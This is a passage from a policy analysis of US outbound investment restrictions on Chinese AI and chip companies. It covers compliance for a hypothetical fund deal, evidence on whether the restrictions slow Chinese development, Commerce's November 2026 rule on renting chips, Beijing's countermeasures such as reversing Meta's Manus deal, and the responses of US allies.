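The case shows that Treasury can find even a small deal by a foreign subsidiary. It is much weaker evidence of the odds of getting caught, because nobody knows how many other investors failed to report. If a report costs $20,000 in legal fees and the likely fine is $200,000, an investor who cared only about money would expect to save by not reporting when the chance of detection is below 10%.

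Under the proposal, Amidi would have had to stop its Chinese fund from investing, rather than just report the investment. If the final rule keeps the current remedies, Treasury could also force a sale, which it cannot do when an investor only fails to report a lawful deal.

### The last steps of the example deal

Suppose the Californian fund wants to close the deal on 20 January 2027, when the current rule will almost certainly still apply. It has checked the company's managers, owners, products, customers and computing bills, and found no sign of military or surveillance work. Because the compute used to train the original model may count towards the threshold, the fund treats the deal as notifiable.

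The fund pays the full $5 million and receives its 8% on 20 January. It then has until 19 February to file the report, with a note explaining both compute figures. If it filed nothing and Treasury later decided the deal was notifiable, the maximum civil fine would be $10 million. If Treasury chose the same fraction of the maximum as in Amidi's case, the fine would be about $5.3 million, more than the fund had invested.

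If negotiations are still going when the new rule takes effect, the fund will probably have to abandon the deal. Treasury's feedback would almost certainly be unfavourable, and an agent that books business trips is unlikely to qualify for a national-interest exemption. The fund should put a clause in the contract that lets it withdraw without paying damages if the deal becomes illegal before closing.

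Treasury's feedback would be more useful if the company had stopped fine-tuning and now only called another developer's model. The fund could then ask whether Treasury still considered the company a developer before risking $5 million.

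## Does cutting off American money slow Chinese AI and chips?

The rule would serve its purpose if it reduced the American money and help that Chinese companies receive, and thereby slowed their development of sensitive AI and chips. A company can lose the money without losing the help or slowing down. If an American fund drops out of a $50 million funding round and Tencent takes its place, the company still has $50 million to spend. If a partner at the fund keeps advising the founders informally, the company still has American help too. There is plenty of evidence about money, much less about help, and almost none about the speed of development.

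### How much Americans invested before the rule

In 2023, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of American investment in Chinese AI companies from 2015 to 2021, based on Crunchbase, a commercial database of company funding. American investors took part in 401 of the 2,299 deals in the study, or 17%. Those deals raised $40.2 billion, or 37% of the $110 billion that Chinese AI companies raised in total.

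The $40.2 billion includes money from non-American investors. Databases usually record the size of a funding round but not how much each investor paid, so if an American fund put $5 million into a $100 million round, the study counted $100 million. The American share was therefore less than 37%, but nobody knows how much less.

The deals with American investors averaged about $100 million, while the others averaged about $37 million. A well-known American name may have attracted other investors, as the official reasoning for the programme suggests, or American funds may have chosen companies that were already popular. Both explanations fit the averages, but only the first implies that a Chinese company would raise less without an American backer.

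The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024) examined five venture capital firms: GGV Capital, GSR Ventures, Qualcomm Ventures, Sequoia Capital China and Walden International. It found they had invested more than $1.9 billion in AI companies that supported China's military or human rights abuses, and at least $1.2 billion in Chinese chip companies. The committee picked these firms because they were big investors in China, so they do not represent American investors in general. It did not estimate how the Chinese companies would have done without the money.

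### Most of the money left before the rule began

American venture investment in China fell 91%, from $14.4 billion in 2018 to $1.3 billion in 2022, according to Rhodium Group figures in The China Project's *Chinese tech will lose more than money*. This drop came before Biden signed his order in August 2023. S&P Global Market Intelligence (2024) measured the full value of funding rounds that included American venture capital, so its totals are higher. Those totals fell from $8.26 billion in 2022 to $3.93 billion in 2023, and the number of deals fell from 216 to 116.

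There was little American investment left to restrict when the current rule took effect in January 2025. American investors provided less than 2% of the $6.9 billion that Chinese technology start-ups raised in the first quarter of 2025, or less than $140 million, according to data from the research company Dealroom in China Innovation Watch's *China's tech VC squeeze widens* (2025).

In 2023, before the rule existed, Ali Ahmadi of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy expected the curbs to have little effect because American investors were already leaving (*US Outbound Investment Screening Programme Targeting Investments in Chinese Tech Companies*).

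But some of them may have left because they expected restrictions. The China Project reports that many American firms reduced their exposure as limits began to seem likely. Sequoia Capital announced in June 2023, two months before Biden's order, that it would separate from its Chinese business. If firms pulled back because they feared a future rule, counting only what happened after January 2025 would understate the effect of American policy.

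China's own problems also drove investors away. TechNode's *No sign of tech war in China VC flows* (2020) found that the early fall in American investment matched a general slowdown in Chinese technology funding. From late 2020, Beijing cracked down on its large internet companies, which made the sector less attractive to investors everywhere. Axios' *China's venture capital collapse* (2024) reported that Chinese funds investing in yuan had retreated along with foreign funds, and the American rule cannot explain why the Chinese funds did so.

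More recently, Beijing has planned to make its leading AI companies get government approval before accepting American money, according to The Next Web's *China plans to block US investment in its top AI firms*. If American investment falls again in 2027, this requirement could account for some of the decline.

### What happened after the rule began

The data company PitchBook tracks venture capital deals in Chinese AI. The totals and percentages below come from *Where Capital Is Flowing in China's AI Market* (Tng and George, 2026). The last column is each total multiplied by its percentage.

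| Period | All AI venture deals | Share of value in deals with a foreign investor | Value of those deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $23.3 billion | Up to 10% | Up to $2.3 billion |
| 2023 | $7.8 billion | 3.7% | $0.3 billion |
| 2025 | $10.5 billion | 7.1% | $0.7 billion |
| 2026, to 12 April | $9.1 billion | 21.6% | $2.0 billion |

Foreign involvement was higher in the rule's first year than in 2023, and it rose again in early 2026. These increases do not show that the rule failed, because "foreign" includes investors from Singapore, Europe and the Gulf. A few big deals can also change the percentage. Four Chinese AI companies closed rounds of $567 million to $2 billion in the first three months of 2026, and foreign participation in two or three of them could account for the latest rise.

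PitchBook's figures for foreign involvement are much lower than CSET's 37% for Americans alone. The two databases cover different kinds of deal and may also define foreign investors differently. Sequoia Capital China, for instance, had an American brand and many American clients but was run from China by a Chinese team. A comparison of American investment before and after the rule needs to use the same database for both periods.

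### A rough test using restricted and unrestricted sectors

A better way to measure the rule's effect would be to compare Chinese industries it restricts with similar ones it does not. A slowing economy should hurt both groups, but the rule should hurt only the restricted group. No published study seems to have done this, but PitchBook's figures allow a rough comparison.

Chinese AI companies raised $11.0 billion in venture deals in 2024, or 20.5% of all Chinese venture investment, and $10.5 billion in 2025, or 19.6%. Total venture investment was therefore about $54 billion in both years. Investment in AI fell by about 5%, while investment outside AI grew by about 1%.

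That difference is too small to mean much, because one doubtful entry changes it substantially. PitchBook's 2025 total includes a $700 million round for DeepSeek, but later reports say the company first took outside money in June 2026. Without that round, AI investment fell by 11% instead of 5%.

The figures by sector make it even harder to attribute the fall to the rule. Venture investment in AI software fell from $5.7 billion to $4.2 billion, but investment in AI chips doubled from $0.8 billion to $1.6 billion, even though the current rule is generally stricter on advanced chips than on software. Less than eight weeks after the rule took effect, Moore Threads, a Beijing company that designs graphics processors, raised $720 million.

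The investment rule did not cause the chip boom. China wants to make its own AI chips because the United States restricts sales of American ones, and this effort seems to have attracted far more Chinese money than the rule drove away. The rule could still have reduced investment below what it would otherwise have been, but these totals cannot show whether it did.

### Who pays for Chinese AI now

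In autumn 2026, DeepSeek raised about 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion), according to earlier reports cited in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). That is one and a half times the total value PitchBook recorded for Chinese AI venture deals in 2025, and about 21 times the value of that year's deals that included at least one foreign investor.

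Company records show where the money came from:

| Investor | Share of the round | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent affiliates | 9.6% | $1.5 billion |
| Three funds backed by CATL, a battery maker | 9.6% | $1.5 billion |
| China Mobile, a state-owned telephone company | 7.7% | $1.2 billion |
| An entity under Citic Securities, a state-backed broker | 7.7% | $1.2 billion |
| Monolith Capital, a Chinese venture firm | 7.2% | $1.1 billion |

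Yicai Global also names the food delivery company Meituan, the car maker Geely and the phone maker Vivo among the investors, but no American venture firm. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions also took part.

Four other Chinese AI companies raised a combined $2.4 billion by listing in Hong Kong within eight days in January 2026. Zhipu and MiniMax develop AI models, and Biren and Iluvatar CoreX design AI chips. The exception for listed shares lets Americans buy shares in such companies once trading begins.

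Gulf investors have also contributed. Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco, joined a round of about $400 million for Zhipu in 2024. PitchBook's published figures do not separate Gulf money from other foreign money, so it is hard to tell how much of the American share Gulf money has replaced.

The Chinese state has far more money to invest than American venture funds ever put into China. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a research brief from Stanford University's SCCEI, reports that government venture funds put $912 billion into AI and other strategic industries over a decade. That averages $91 billion a year, about six times American venture investment in China at its 2018 peak. State-linked investors joined fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and more than 140 in 2025, according to Tng and George.

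The Stanford brief offers mixed evidence on whether state funds would spend the money badly. Government funds tended to pick companies that had produced less software than those private investors chose, but the government-backed companies grew faster after the investment.

#### Evidence that state money replaces private money

The most relevant study of substitution, *Coming to the Rescue*, covers tariffs rather than investment rules. It examines Chinese venture capital during the trade war that began in 2018, comparing industries that American tariffs hit hard with less exposed ones, before and after the tariffs. This comparison removes trends common to both groups.

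Private venture funds cut their investments in the exposed industries, while government funds kept investing. Start-ups in those industries, especially the more innovative ones, became more likely to get further money from government funds. Exposed start-ups innovated more in areas where the government was already an active venture investor.

This is good evidence that Beijing supports technology companies when American policy hurts them, but weaker evidence that government money can replace American money. Tariffs reduce a company's sales, whereas an investment ban removes one group of investors without reducing its sales. Lost investors should be easier to replace after a ban, because the company is still as attractive to other investors.

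A simple calculation shows why replacement matters. Suppose the rule stops Americans from investing $500 million a year in Chinese AI:

| Share that other investors replace | Net loss to Chinese AI companies | As a share of 2025 AI venture investment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $500 million | 4.8% |
| Half | $250 million | 2.4% |
| 90% | $50 million | 0.5% |

The real figures are unknown, but famous companies can probably replace nearly all the American money they lose. Investor demand for DeepSeek was so strong that the company reportedly doubled its fundraising target from 50 billion to 100 billion yuan and then raised it again. But early-stage investment in Chinese AI fell from $10.4 billion in 2021 to $3.3 billion in 2025, so an unknown start-up that loses an American investor in its first year may have trouble finding another.

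### Does American help come with the money?

The House committee found that the five venture firms gave Chinese companies expertise and credibility as well as cash. This finding is better evidence than a list of deals because the committee investigated the firms and obtained some of their internal documents. But the committee did not measure what difference the help made.

The effect is hard to measure. According to Fox Business' *US weighs restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms*, CSET warned that transaction data reveal little about how common or valuable benefits such as coaching and networking are. A database records that a fund invested $10 million, but not whether a partner then regularly helped the company recruit engineers or had no further contact with it.

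Some of the best evidence that knowledge travels with investment comes from research on investment into the United States rather than out of it. Paine, Townsend and Xu (2025) reviewed research on foreign investment in American start-ups and on the 2018 law that expanded CFIUS's powers to restrict it. They conclude that foreign investment leads to measurable flows of knowledge across borders.

This research supports the general idea behind the outbound rule, but it is less direct evidence for Treasury's concern that Chinese companies learn from American investors, though they probably do. When a Chinese fund invests in a Californian start-up, the security worry is instead that the investor learns from the company. If investment in Shenzhen works the same way, American funds there bring knowledge home, and a ban would stop that too.

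The benefits of past American help may also outlast American ownership. After Sequoia's Chinese business separated from its American parent, it continued as HongShan, with the same leadership and years of experience in American-style venture investing. It can still teach start-ups how to hire, set prices and plan a stock market listing, and a ban in 2027 would not remove that knowledge. HongShan may now find it harder to introduce a founder to customers in California, but that would be a smaller loss than Treasury's argument suggests.

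### Has Chinese development slowed?

DeepSeek is the most obvious evidence that Chinese companies can make rapid progress without American investors. High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that DeepSeek's founder also ran, funded the development of V3 and R1. DeepSeek had no American venture capital at the time, so withdrawing such investment could not have slowed either model.

DeepSeek was unusual, though, because few start-ups have a hedge fund behind them. Its success shows that a Chinese AI company can become strong without American money, but other companies might still have progressed faster with American money and advice.

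It is also too early to tell whether the current rule has kept new companies from starting or held back those that are still very small. The rule is less than two years old, while Chinese AI companies that went public or were sold in 2025 had typically taken nearly ten years to reach that point.

Export controls make the effect of investment restrictions even harder to see. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the 2022 limits. If a Chinese developer fell behind in 2025, the cause would more likely be a shortage of good chips than a lack of American investors.

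### Commerce's November 2026 rule on renting chips

The latest export control took effect on 19 November 2026, four weeks after Treasury published its proposal. It deals with Chinese companies that cannot import advanced chips but use them over the internet. Before it took effect, a Beijing AI developer that could not buy 2,000 Nvidia H100s might rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also covers companies from other countries under an American arms embargo. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, will decide on applications case by case.

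Computing power becomes significant above a total processing performance of 12 million, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. An H100 does about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 16,000, and the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take about four months to do the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3. They would need more than a year to reach 10²⁵ operations, the general threshold for an investment ban under the current rule. Under the Commerce limit, a developer could therefore still train a model like V3 on rented chips, but would find it much harder to keep up with companies that use tens of thousands of chips.

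The rule contains several other provisions:

- Data centres that share their work as a single system count together, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among linked buildings.
- Data centres that already provide more than the limit to Chinese companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Commerce considers likely routes for diverting them to China. American-owned buyers there are exempt if the supplier meets reporting requirements.
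- The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend products and posts.

John Moolenaar said the rule would help protect America's lead in AI (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

Restricting access to advanced chips has a better chance of slowing Chinese AI than the investment rule does, because the chips are much harder to replace than money. Tencent's money buys as much as an American investor's, but Huawei's processors are slower than Nvidia's best, and China cannot make enough of them. Chinese developers got around the chip controls for years by renting chips. When the controls do work, though, developers have to use fewer or worse chips, and the effect can appear within months.

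The two policies also affect each other. DeepSeek has nearly $16 billion but faces restrictions on buying the chips it most wants, so another $50 million from an American fund would add very little to its computing power. Money matters more to companies trying to build Chinese alternatives to the restricted chips and machines.

### Why the investment rule might still help

The most persuasive example for supporters is more than 20 years old. SMIC, now China's largest chip manufacturer, probably could not have built its first Shanghai factory in the early 2000s without American investors such as Walden International, according to *South China Morning Post* reporters Jiang, Pan and Deng. SMIC later made the Mate 60 Pro's processor.

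Comparing annual totals would miss an effect like this, because American investors provided a small fraction of all the money invested in Chinese chips, but some of their money reached an important company when few others would take the risk. The same report mentions experts who doubt that yuan funds can replace dollar funds, which tend to wait longer for profits and accept more risk.

China had much less capital in 2000 than it has now, which weakens the comparison. The argument is still plausible for technologies that Chinese investors consider too speculative to fund. It supports restricting early investments in a few critical fields, such as lithography, but gives little support to a ban that also covers recipe apps.

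Paine and colleagues offer another reason to expect some effect. They found that restricting foreign investors reduced the capital available to American start-ups, disrupted investor networks and may have reduced innovation. The effects also reached companies and investors that the restrictions did not target. If start-ups in the United States, the world's largest venture capital market, could not fully replace their foreign investors, Chinese start-ups may struggle to do so too. China's state funds could make up some of the loss, but they did not prevent early-stage AI investment from falling by two-thirds after 2021.

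Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in testimony to a congressional commission that the United States should stop offering China capital as a substitute for the know-how that export controls restrict (Scissors 2024). It seems inconsistent for Washington to ban sales of chip-making machines to China while American funds pay Chinese engineers to invent replacements. Ending that support could be worthwhile even if it slowed the engineers only slightly, as long as it cost Americans little.

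The rule also gives the government information, because it makes investors report deals. Scissors complained that the United States had very poor data on where its investors' money went, and CSET found that the government could not effectively monitor investment in Chinese AI. The reports fix part of this problem, though the proposed ban would largely end them for AI.

### What American investors would lose

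The obvious cost of cutting off investment is lost profit for American investors. *Examining US Investments in China* (Gao, 2023) describes two decades in which American venture investors profited from China's growth while Chinese companies used their capital to develop technology. There are still profits to be made. Investors valued Moonshot AI, a Beijing model developer, at $2.5 billion in February 2024 and $10 billion in January 2026. A $10 million stake bought at the earlier price would have been worth $40 million at the later one, less the dilution from new shares.

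Scissors is less worried about lost profits. He thinks restrictions would leave most investors safer, citing the poor performance of Chinese securities markets and the lack of reliable information about Chinese companies. Moonshot is also an unusually favorable example, since most start-ups never quadruple in value. American funds would lose the same profits whether a ban hurt China a lot or not at all, so their losses are worth accepting only if the ban achieves something.

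Losing insight into Chinese companies may matter more to the government. An American investor with a board seat sees a Chinese company's plans, customers, hiring and technical problems long before the public does. Some of that knowledge reaches other Americans through ordinary business contacts. If Americans leave and Saudi or Chinese investors replace them, the company's work can continue while fewer people in the United States understand it.

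When Biden issued his order, Jordan Schneider and Ryan Hauser of the newsletter ChinaTalk wrote in *Outbound Investment Controls* (2023) that the "key question" was how indispensable American venture capital is to Chinese companies in sensitive fields. On present evidence, it is not indispensable to leading AI developers, which are offered more Chinese money than they ask for. It could still be important to a few young companies, but nobody has good data on them.

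A ban is therefore unlikely to noticeably slow Chinese AI as a whole. It could slow particular start-ups, mostly by depriving them of experienced advisers rather than cash. That would be a reasonable goal for a narrow rule, but a small benefit for one as broad as the proposal.

### Data that could settle the question

Treasury already has better information than academics do about part of the market. Each report it receives gives the price the American investor paid, not just the size of the round. Treasury could publish yearly totals by technology and stage without naming anyone. It could include them in the report on enforcement and other matters that the COINS Act requires it to send Congress by June 2027 and every year after that.

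| Claim | Data that would test it | Result that would favour the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Less American money | Amounts that individual American investors paid, from the same source before and after the rule | American investment falls faster in restricted fields than in similar unrestricted ones |
| Less American help | Board seats, introductions, foreign customers and senior hires at start-ups with and without American backers | Start-ups that lose American backers replace the money but not the contacts |
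| Slower development | Chip performance, model test results and time to a working product at the same companies | Companies that relied on Americans fall behind similar companies that did not |

Researchers could start with Chinese AI companies that had American investors before August 2023. They could match each with a company of the same age, size and field that had only Chinese investors, and follow both for several years. The main difficulty is that American funds may have picked better companies, so researchers would need to check that both groups were growing at the same rate before 2023.

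The proposal would make its own effect on AI harder to measure. The current thresholds separate mostly similar companies, such as one that trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another that used 1.1 × 10²⁵. A study could compare how they fared when Americans could invest in only one of them. A ban on investing in any AI developer would leave no unrestricted AI developers for comparison.

Biotechnology offers a better opportunity to measure the effect of investment restrictions. The proposed ban on drug investments might not cover companies that rely only on chemistry. These companies work in the same industry and economy as the companies it would cover, and often sell to the same customers. If Treasury keeps this distinction, researchers could compare how much money each group raises and how many new drugs it brings to human trials. They should start collecting data now, before investors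 change their plans in response to the final rule.

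## How China and US allies have responded

China's Ministry of Commerce condemned the proposal on 24 October 2026, two days after Treasury published it. An unnamed spokesperson expressed "grave concern" and "firm opposition" and said the rules went against what Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed, according to Xinhua's *China voices firm opposition to U.S. proposal to expand outbound investment curbs* (2026). China reserved the right to take "corresponding measures", but the spokesperson did not describe them. The ministry also called the proposal discriminatory and urged Washington to stop the expansion, according to The Straits Times' *China urges US to halt proposed expansion of outbound investment curbs* (2026).

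The spokesperson also said the limits would hurt American companies, because investing in China was investing in the future. That claim is hard to reconcile with what Chinese regulators reportedly told AI companies six months earlier.

### China's limits on American money

In April 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and other regulators reportedly told several private technology companies to refuse American capital unless the government explicitly approved it. Bloomberg Law's *China to Curb US Investment in Tech Companies After Meta Deal* (2026) names Moonshot AI as one of them, and Reuters adds StepFun, another AI start-up.

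These reports rest on anonymous sources, and The Next Web noted that no Chinese official had confirmed them. Reuters corrected its story to say that regulators had "decided on" restrictions for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, rather than "told" ByteDance about them. An American investor therefore has no published text to consult and has to ask the company what officials have told it.

If the reports are right, both governments are restricting the same kinds of deals for opposite reasons. Washington thinks American investors bring Chinese companies valuable help, while Beijing seems to fear that they take valuable technology away, and both can be true of the same investment. The American ban would still block some deals that Beijing allows, because Beijing can approve deals it likes and its guidance seems to be aimed at leading companies, while the US proposal would also cover small ones.

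### How Beijing undid Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus moved its headquarters and core employees to Singapore in the summer of 2025 and dismantled its operations in China, according to the law firm O'Melveny. Benchmark had invested in Manus a few months earlier. In late December, Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion. Less than two weeks later, Commerce Ministry spokesperson He Yadong said Chinese government departments would evaluate the purchase, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta's $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026).

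In March 2026 China barred two co-founders of Manus, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving the country, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the NDRC issued a one-line order to "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations", as translated in Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026). The order required the parties to withdraw from Meta's acquisition of Manus, which they had completed four months earlier. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) called the move unexpected and linked it to concern about the transfer of advanced technology.

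The order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular company. O'Melveny takes this as a sign that Beijing was looking past the Singaporean registration. In the firm's view, a company that moves abroad remains subject to Chinese scrutiny if its core technology, founders or research came from mainland China or still have ties there.

Tencent and other former shareholders bought Manus back from Meta, as Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported in August. *136亿！曝腾讯牵头赎回Manus* (毕, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report on the talks in July, when the buyers were discussing the same $2 billion valuation that Meta had paid. Benchmark was not expected to take part, and Manus was to stay in Singapore with Tencent as a minority shareholder. Manus's annual revenue, projected from recent sales, had grown from $100 million at the time of Meta's purchase to between $400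 million and $500 million, so Meta received nothing for that growth if the price did not change.

Part of that growth may have come from Meta's customers and distribution, and one of the newspaper's sources doubted that it would continue without them. If Meta did contribute, that would support Treasury's belief that American owners bring more than money, though demand for AI agents was rising anyway.

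The American rule would probably have allowed Meta's purchase under its exception for full buyouts, because a Manus owned by Meta and run from Singapore would probably no longer have counted as Chinese. Beijing wanted the opposite result and got it. The proposed AI ban would apply to an American investment in Manus today if the company's Chinese founders still direct its management.

### China's new rules on moving abroad

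Beijing used its review of foreign investment in China, roughly its version of CFIUS, to undo the Manus deal. It has since strengthened its rules on Chinese investment abroad with a regulation from the State Council, China's cabinet, that took effect on 1 July 2026. China Briefing's *China's New ODI Regulation* (2026) explains that the regulation covers indirect structures and the acquisition of control or management rights as well as ordinary purchases. It may therefore apply to the holding companies that founders set up in Singapore or the Cayman Islands. Officials can also supervise an investment throughout its life instead of only at the start.

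*China’s new regulation on outbound investment takes effect* (Ma, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's outbound investment regulation lets officials investigate and take measures if Chinese investors meet barriers abroad. This might give Beijing a legal basis for some of the "corresponding measures" it has threatened, although the American proposal restricts American investors, not Chinese ones. *Beijing asserts control over China’s offshore tech transfers with landmark law* (Jennings, 2026) describes observers who saw the regulation as permitting retaliation and restricting leaks of research.

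The NDRC published more detailed measures on 22 October, the same day as Treasury's proposal, but these implement the July regulation, so they were not a reply to Washington. The measures took effect on 1 December and explicitly treat individual residents as investors, according to Xinhua's *China issues revised administrative measures for outbound investment* (2026). Investors must also report foreign demands to hand over technology or sell their stakes, as China Economic Review's *China tightens rules on outbound capital* (2026) notes.

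Most projects abroad do not need approval under these measures. Global Times' *China’s revised administrative measures for outbound investment take effect* (2026) sets out the procedure:

| Project abroad | What the investor must do |
|---|---|
| In a conflict zone or a sensitive sector, such as weapons development | Get the NDRC's approval |
| Other direct investment of $300 million or more, or by a central state-owned company | File with the NDRC |
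| Smaller direct investment by other companies | File with the province |

Chinese analysts quoted by Global Times reject the charge that Beijing is building an "economic fortress" to lock in capital and technology. Their objection is reasonable for a company opening a car factory in Hungary, because it normally only has to file with the Chinese authorities. AI founders have more reason to worry, because the Manus case shows that officials can intervene long after a company has moved abroad.

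### A company caught between the two governments

The Singapore company in the running example could try to become acceptable to American investors by cutting its ties to China one at a time, but each cut would bring it closer to the situation in which Beijing stopped Manus.

| Situation of the company | American investment under the proposal | Risk in China |
|---|---|---|
| Registered in Singapore, with most engineers in Shenzhen | Prohibited | Officials may tell it to refuse American money |
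| Engineers move to Singapore, but the Chinese founder keeps control | Still prohibited | Officials may object to technology leaving the country |
| Founder sells control to foreign owners | Probably allowed | Officials may cancel the sale or stop the founder from travelling |
| Engineers and control return to Shenzhen | Prohibited | Low, if it takes only Chinese money |

The last option looks easiest for a company that can raise enough in yuan. A founder who wants American backing would do better to start abroad with technology developed there, since Beijing has a weaker claim to a project that was never in China. Under the proposed control test, a founder with Chinese citizenship would still have to give up control or register the company in the United States.

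American funds also risk having China cancel a purchase that the US government has allowed. A fund may then have to sell what it bought to whichever buyers China accepts.

### The trade truce

In autumn 2025, the United States and China met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a truce in their trade war. The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026, but Bessent announced on 23 September that it would last until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). Treasury published the proposal 29 days after his announcement.

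The governments also agreed to discuss tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods, according to The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. *Trump says Board of Trade has brought 'greater balance' to US-China ties* (Renshaw and Singh, 2026) reports that Trump credited "greater balance" to a Board of Trade the two had agreed to form in May. But the talks ended without any tariff changes, according to China Briefing's *Shenzhen APEC 2026* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain.

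The truce expires about nine weeks before the deadline for the final investment rule, so Treasury will be finishing the rule while the two governments decide whether to extend the truce again or replace it. Bessent is responsible for both, since he heads Treasury and negotiates with China's vice premier, He Lifeng.

### Is the rule a limit on Trump's deal-making?

Rhodium Group sees the proposal as confirmation that competition over technology will impose "hard limits" on Trump's willingness to make deals with Beijing. Treasury could have kept the computing thresholds for AI and left out biotechnology, which Congress did not require it to cover, but it proposed broad bans in both fields during trade talks. Commerce's restrictions on renting chips then took effect the day Trump met Xi. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cites analysts who think new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff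 deal will test the détente.

The timing of the investment proposal is weaker evidence, because Treasury had to publish a draft at about this time to meet Congress's deadline, whatever Trump wanted.

A recent precedent also counts against Rhodium's reading, because the administration has already suspended a technology restriction in exchange for something it badly needed from Beijing. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. It suspended that change for a year as part of the Busan truce, in which China suspended new export controls on rare earths.

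The outbound rule would be harder to trade away because it implements a law. Trump cannot remove China from the list of countries or AI from the list of sectors without Congress. But Treasury could narrow the meaning of "develop", reduce the biotechnology ban to a reporting requirement, or grant more national-interest exemptions. Each of these changes would have some value to Beijing.

There seems to be no public sign so far that Washington has offered any of this. On 10 November Bessent said the American aim was to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He described a new Board of Investment as a forum for discussing market access for American companies and predictability for Chinese ones, and did not mention the outbound rule. The board would still be a natural place for China to raise the rule.

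If the final rule is narrower than the proposal, outsiders may not be able to tell why. American drug companies are asking for some changes that Beijing would also welcome, so Treasury could make a concession to China and present it as a response to public comments. Rhodium's reading would be much more convincing if Treasury kept the AI ban intact after a large tariff deal.

### What US allies have done

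In May 2023, leaders of the G7 group of rich democracies said measures on outbound investment could be an important addition to export controls and the screening of incoming investment, but they did not promise to adopt any. The table shows the main measures in place by the end of 2025. Governments may have added others since.

| Place | Measure | Binding on investors? | A local fund buys 8% of a private Beijing AI developer |
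|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The European Commission recommends that member states review investments abroad in chips, AI and quantum technology | No | Allowed, but a government may ask about it |
| United Kingdom | The National Security and Investment Act lets ministers review and block some purchases abroad | Yes, for some deals | Usually allowed |
| Japan | Investors must give advance notice of investments abroad in a few industries, such as weapons | Yes, but not for AI or chips in general | Usually allowed |
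| South Korea | Companies need approval for, or must report, exports of designated technologies | Yes, but it covers technology rather than money | Usually allowed if no such technology goes with the money |
| Taiwan | Investors need government approval to invest in mainland China | Yes | Needs approval |

The European measure is a monitoring exercise. In January 2025, the Commission asked member states to examine deals going back to the start of 2021 and report their findings by 30 June 2026. It wanted to find out whether European money and know-how were creating security risks before deciding whether to restrict such deals. The United States, by contrast, banned some deals while it still had poor data on what its investors were doing.

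The British law is stricter, but was not designed as an outbound investment rule. Ministers can review the purchase of a stake in a foreign company that does business in the United Kingdom or supplies customers there. The purchase must usually give the buyer more than 25% of the shares or votes, or material influence over the company's policy. A London fund that bought 30% of a Chinese chip designer with British customers could face a review, but one that bought 8% and had no say in the company usually would not.

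Taiwan's approval system is older than the American programme and covers far more than advanced technology, because Taiwan has long feared that its industries would move to the mainland. It is the only system in the table that generally requires permission for a small stake in a Chinese AI company. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still asking how the American rule would affect US competitiveness compared with "major economies that lack such regimes".

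### How Washington could press its partners

The COINS Act directs the administration to coordinate with other countries and encourage them to develop similar programmes. Rhodium Group expects the administration to use trade agreements for this. In recent deals, partners have accepted broad clauses on economic security in return for lower American tariffs. The administration could argue that such a clause obliges a partner to restrict investment in China, and threaten to raise tariffs again if the partner does not.

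The European Union and the United States agreed to cooperate on reviews of inbound and outbound investment in an August 2025 joint statement, which also capped tariffs on most European goods at 15%. Europe could keep that promise by sharing what its monitoring finds, so Washington would have to ask for much more to get a European investment ban. China could threaten European exporters if Brussels agreed to a ban.

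Washington can also reward countries that have their own programmes. The current rule lets Treasury exempt certain deals involving a third country whose government already addresses the same security risks. If Treasury kept this exception and used it generously, American funds could find it easier to invest in those countries.

American companies want allies to adopt similar rules because American companies lose business when allies don't have them. If the Californian fund had to sell its 8% stake in the Singapore company, a London fund could buy it. The Congressional Research Service notes that American business groups worry about foreign competitors taking their share of the Chinese market.

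Rhodium Group also warns of "indirect dependencies". If a Swiss company bought the Suzhou drug developer and sold its drug to hospitals in Ohio, Americans would depend on Chinese research as much as before, but through the Swiss company.

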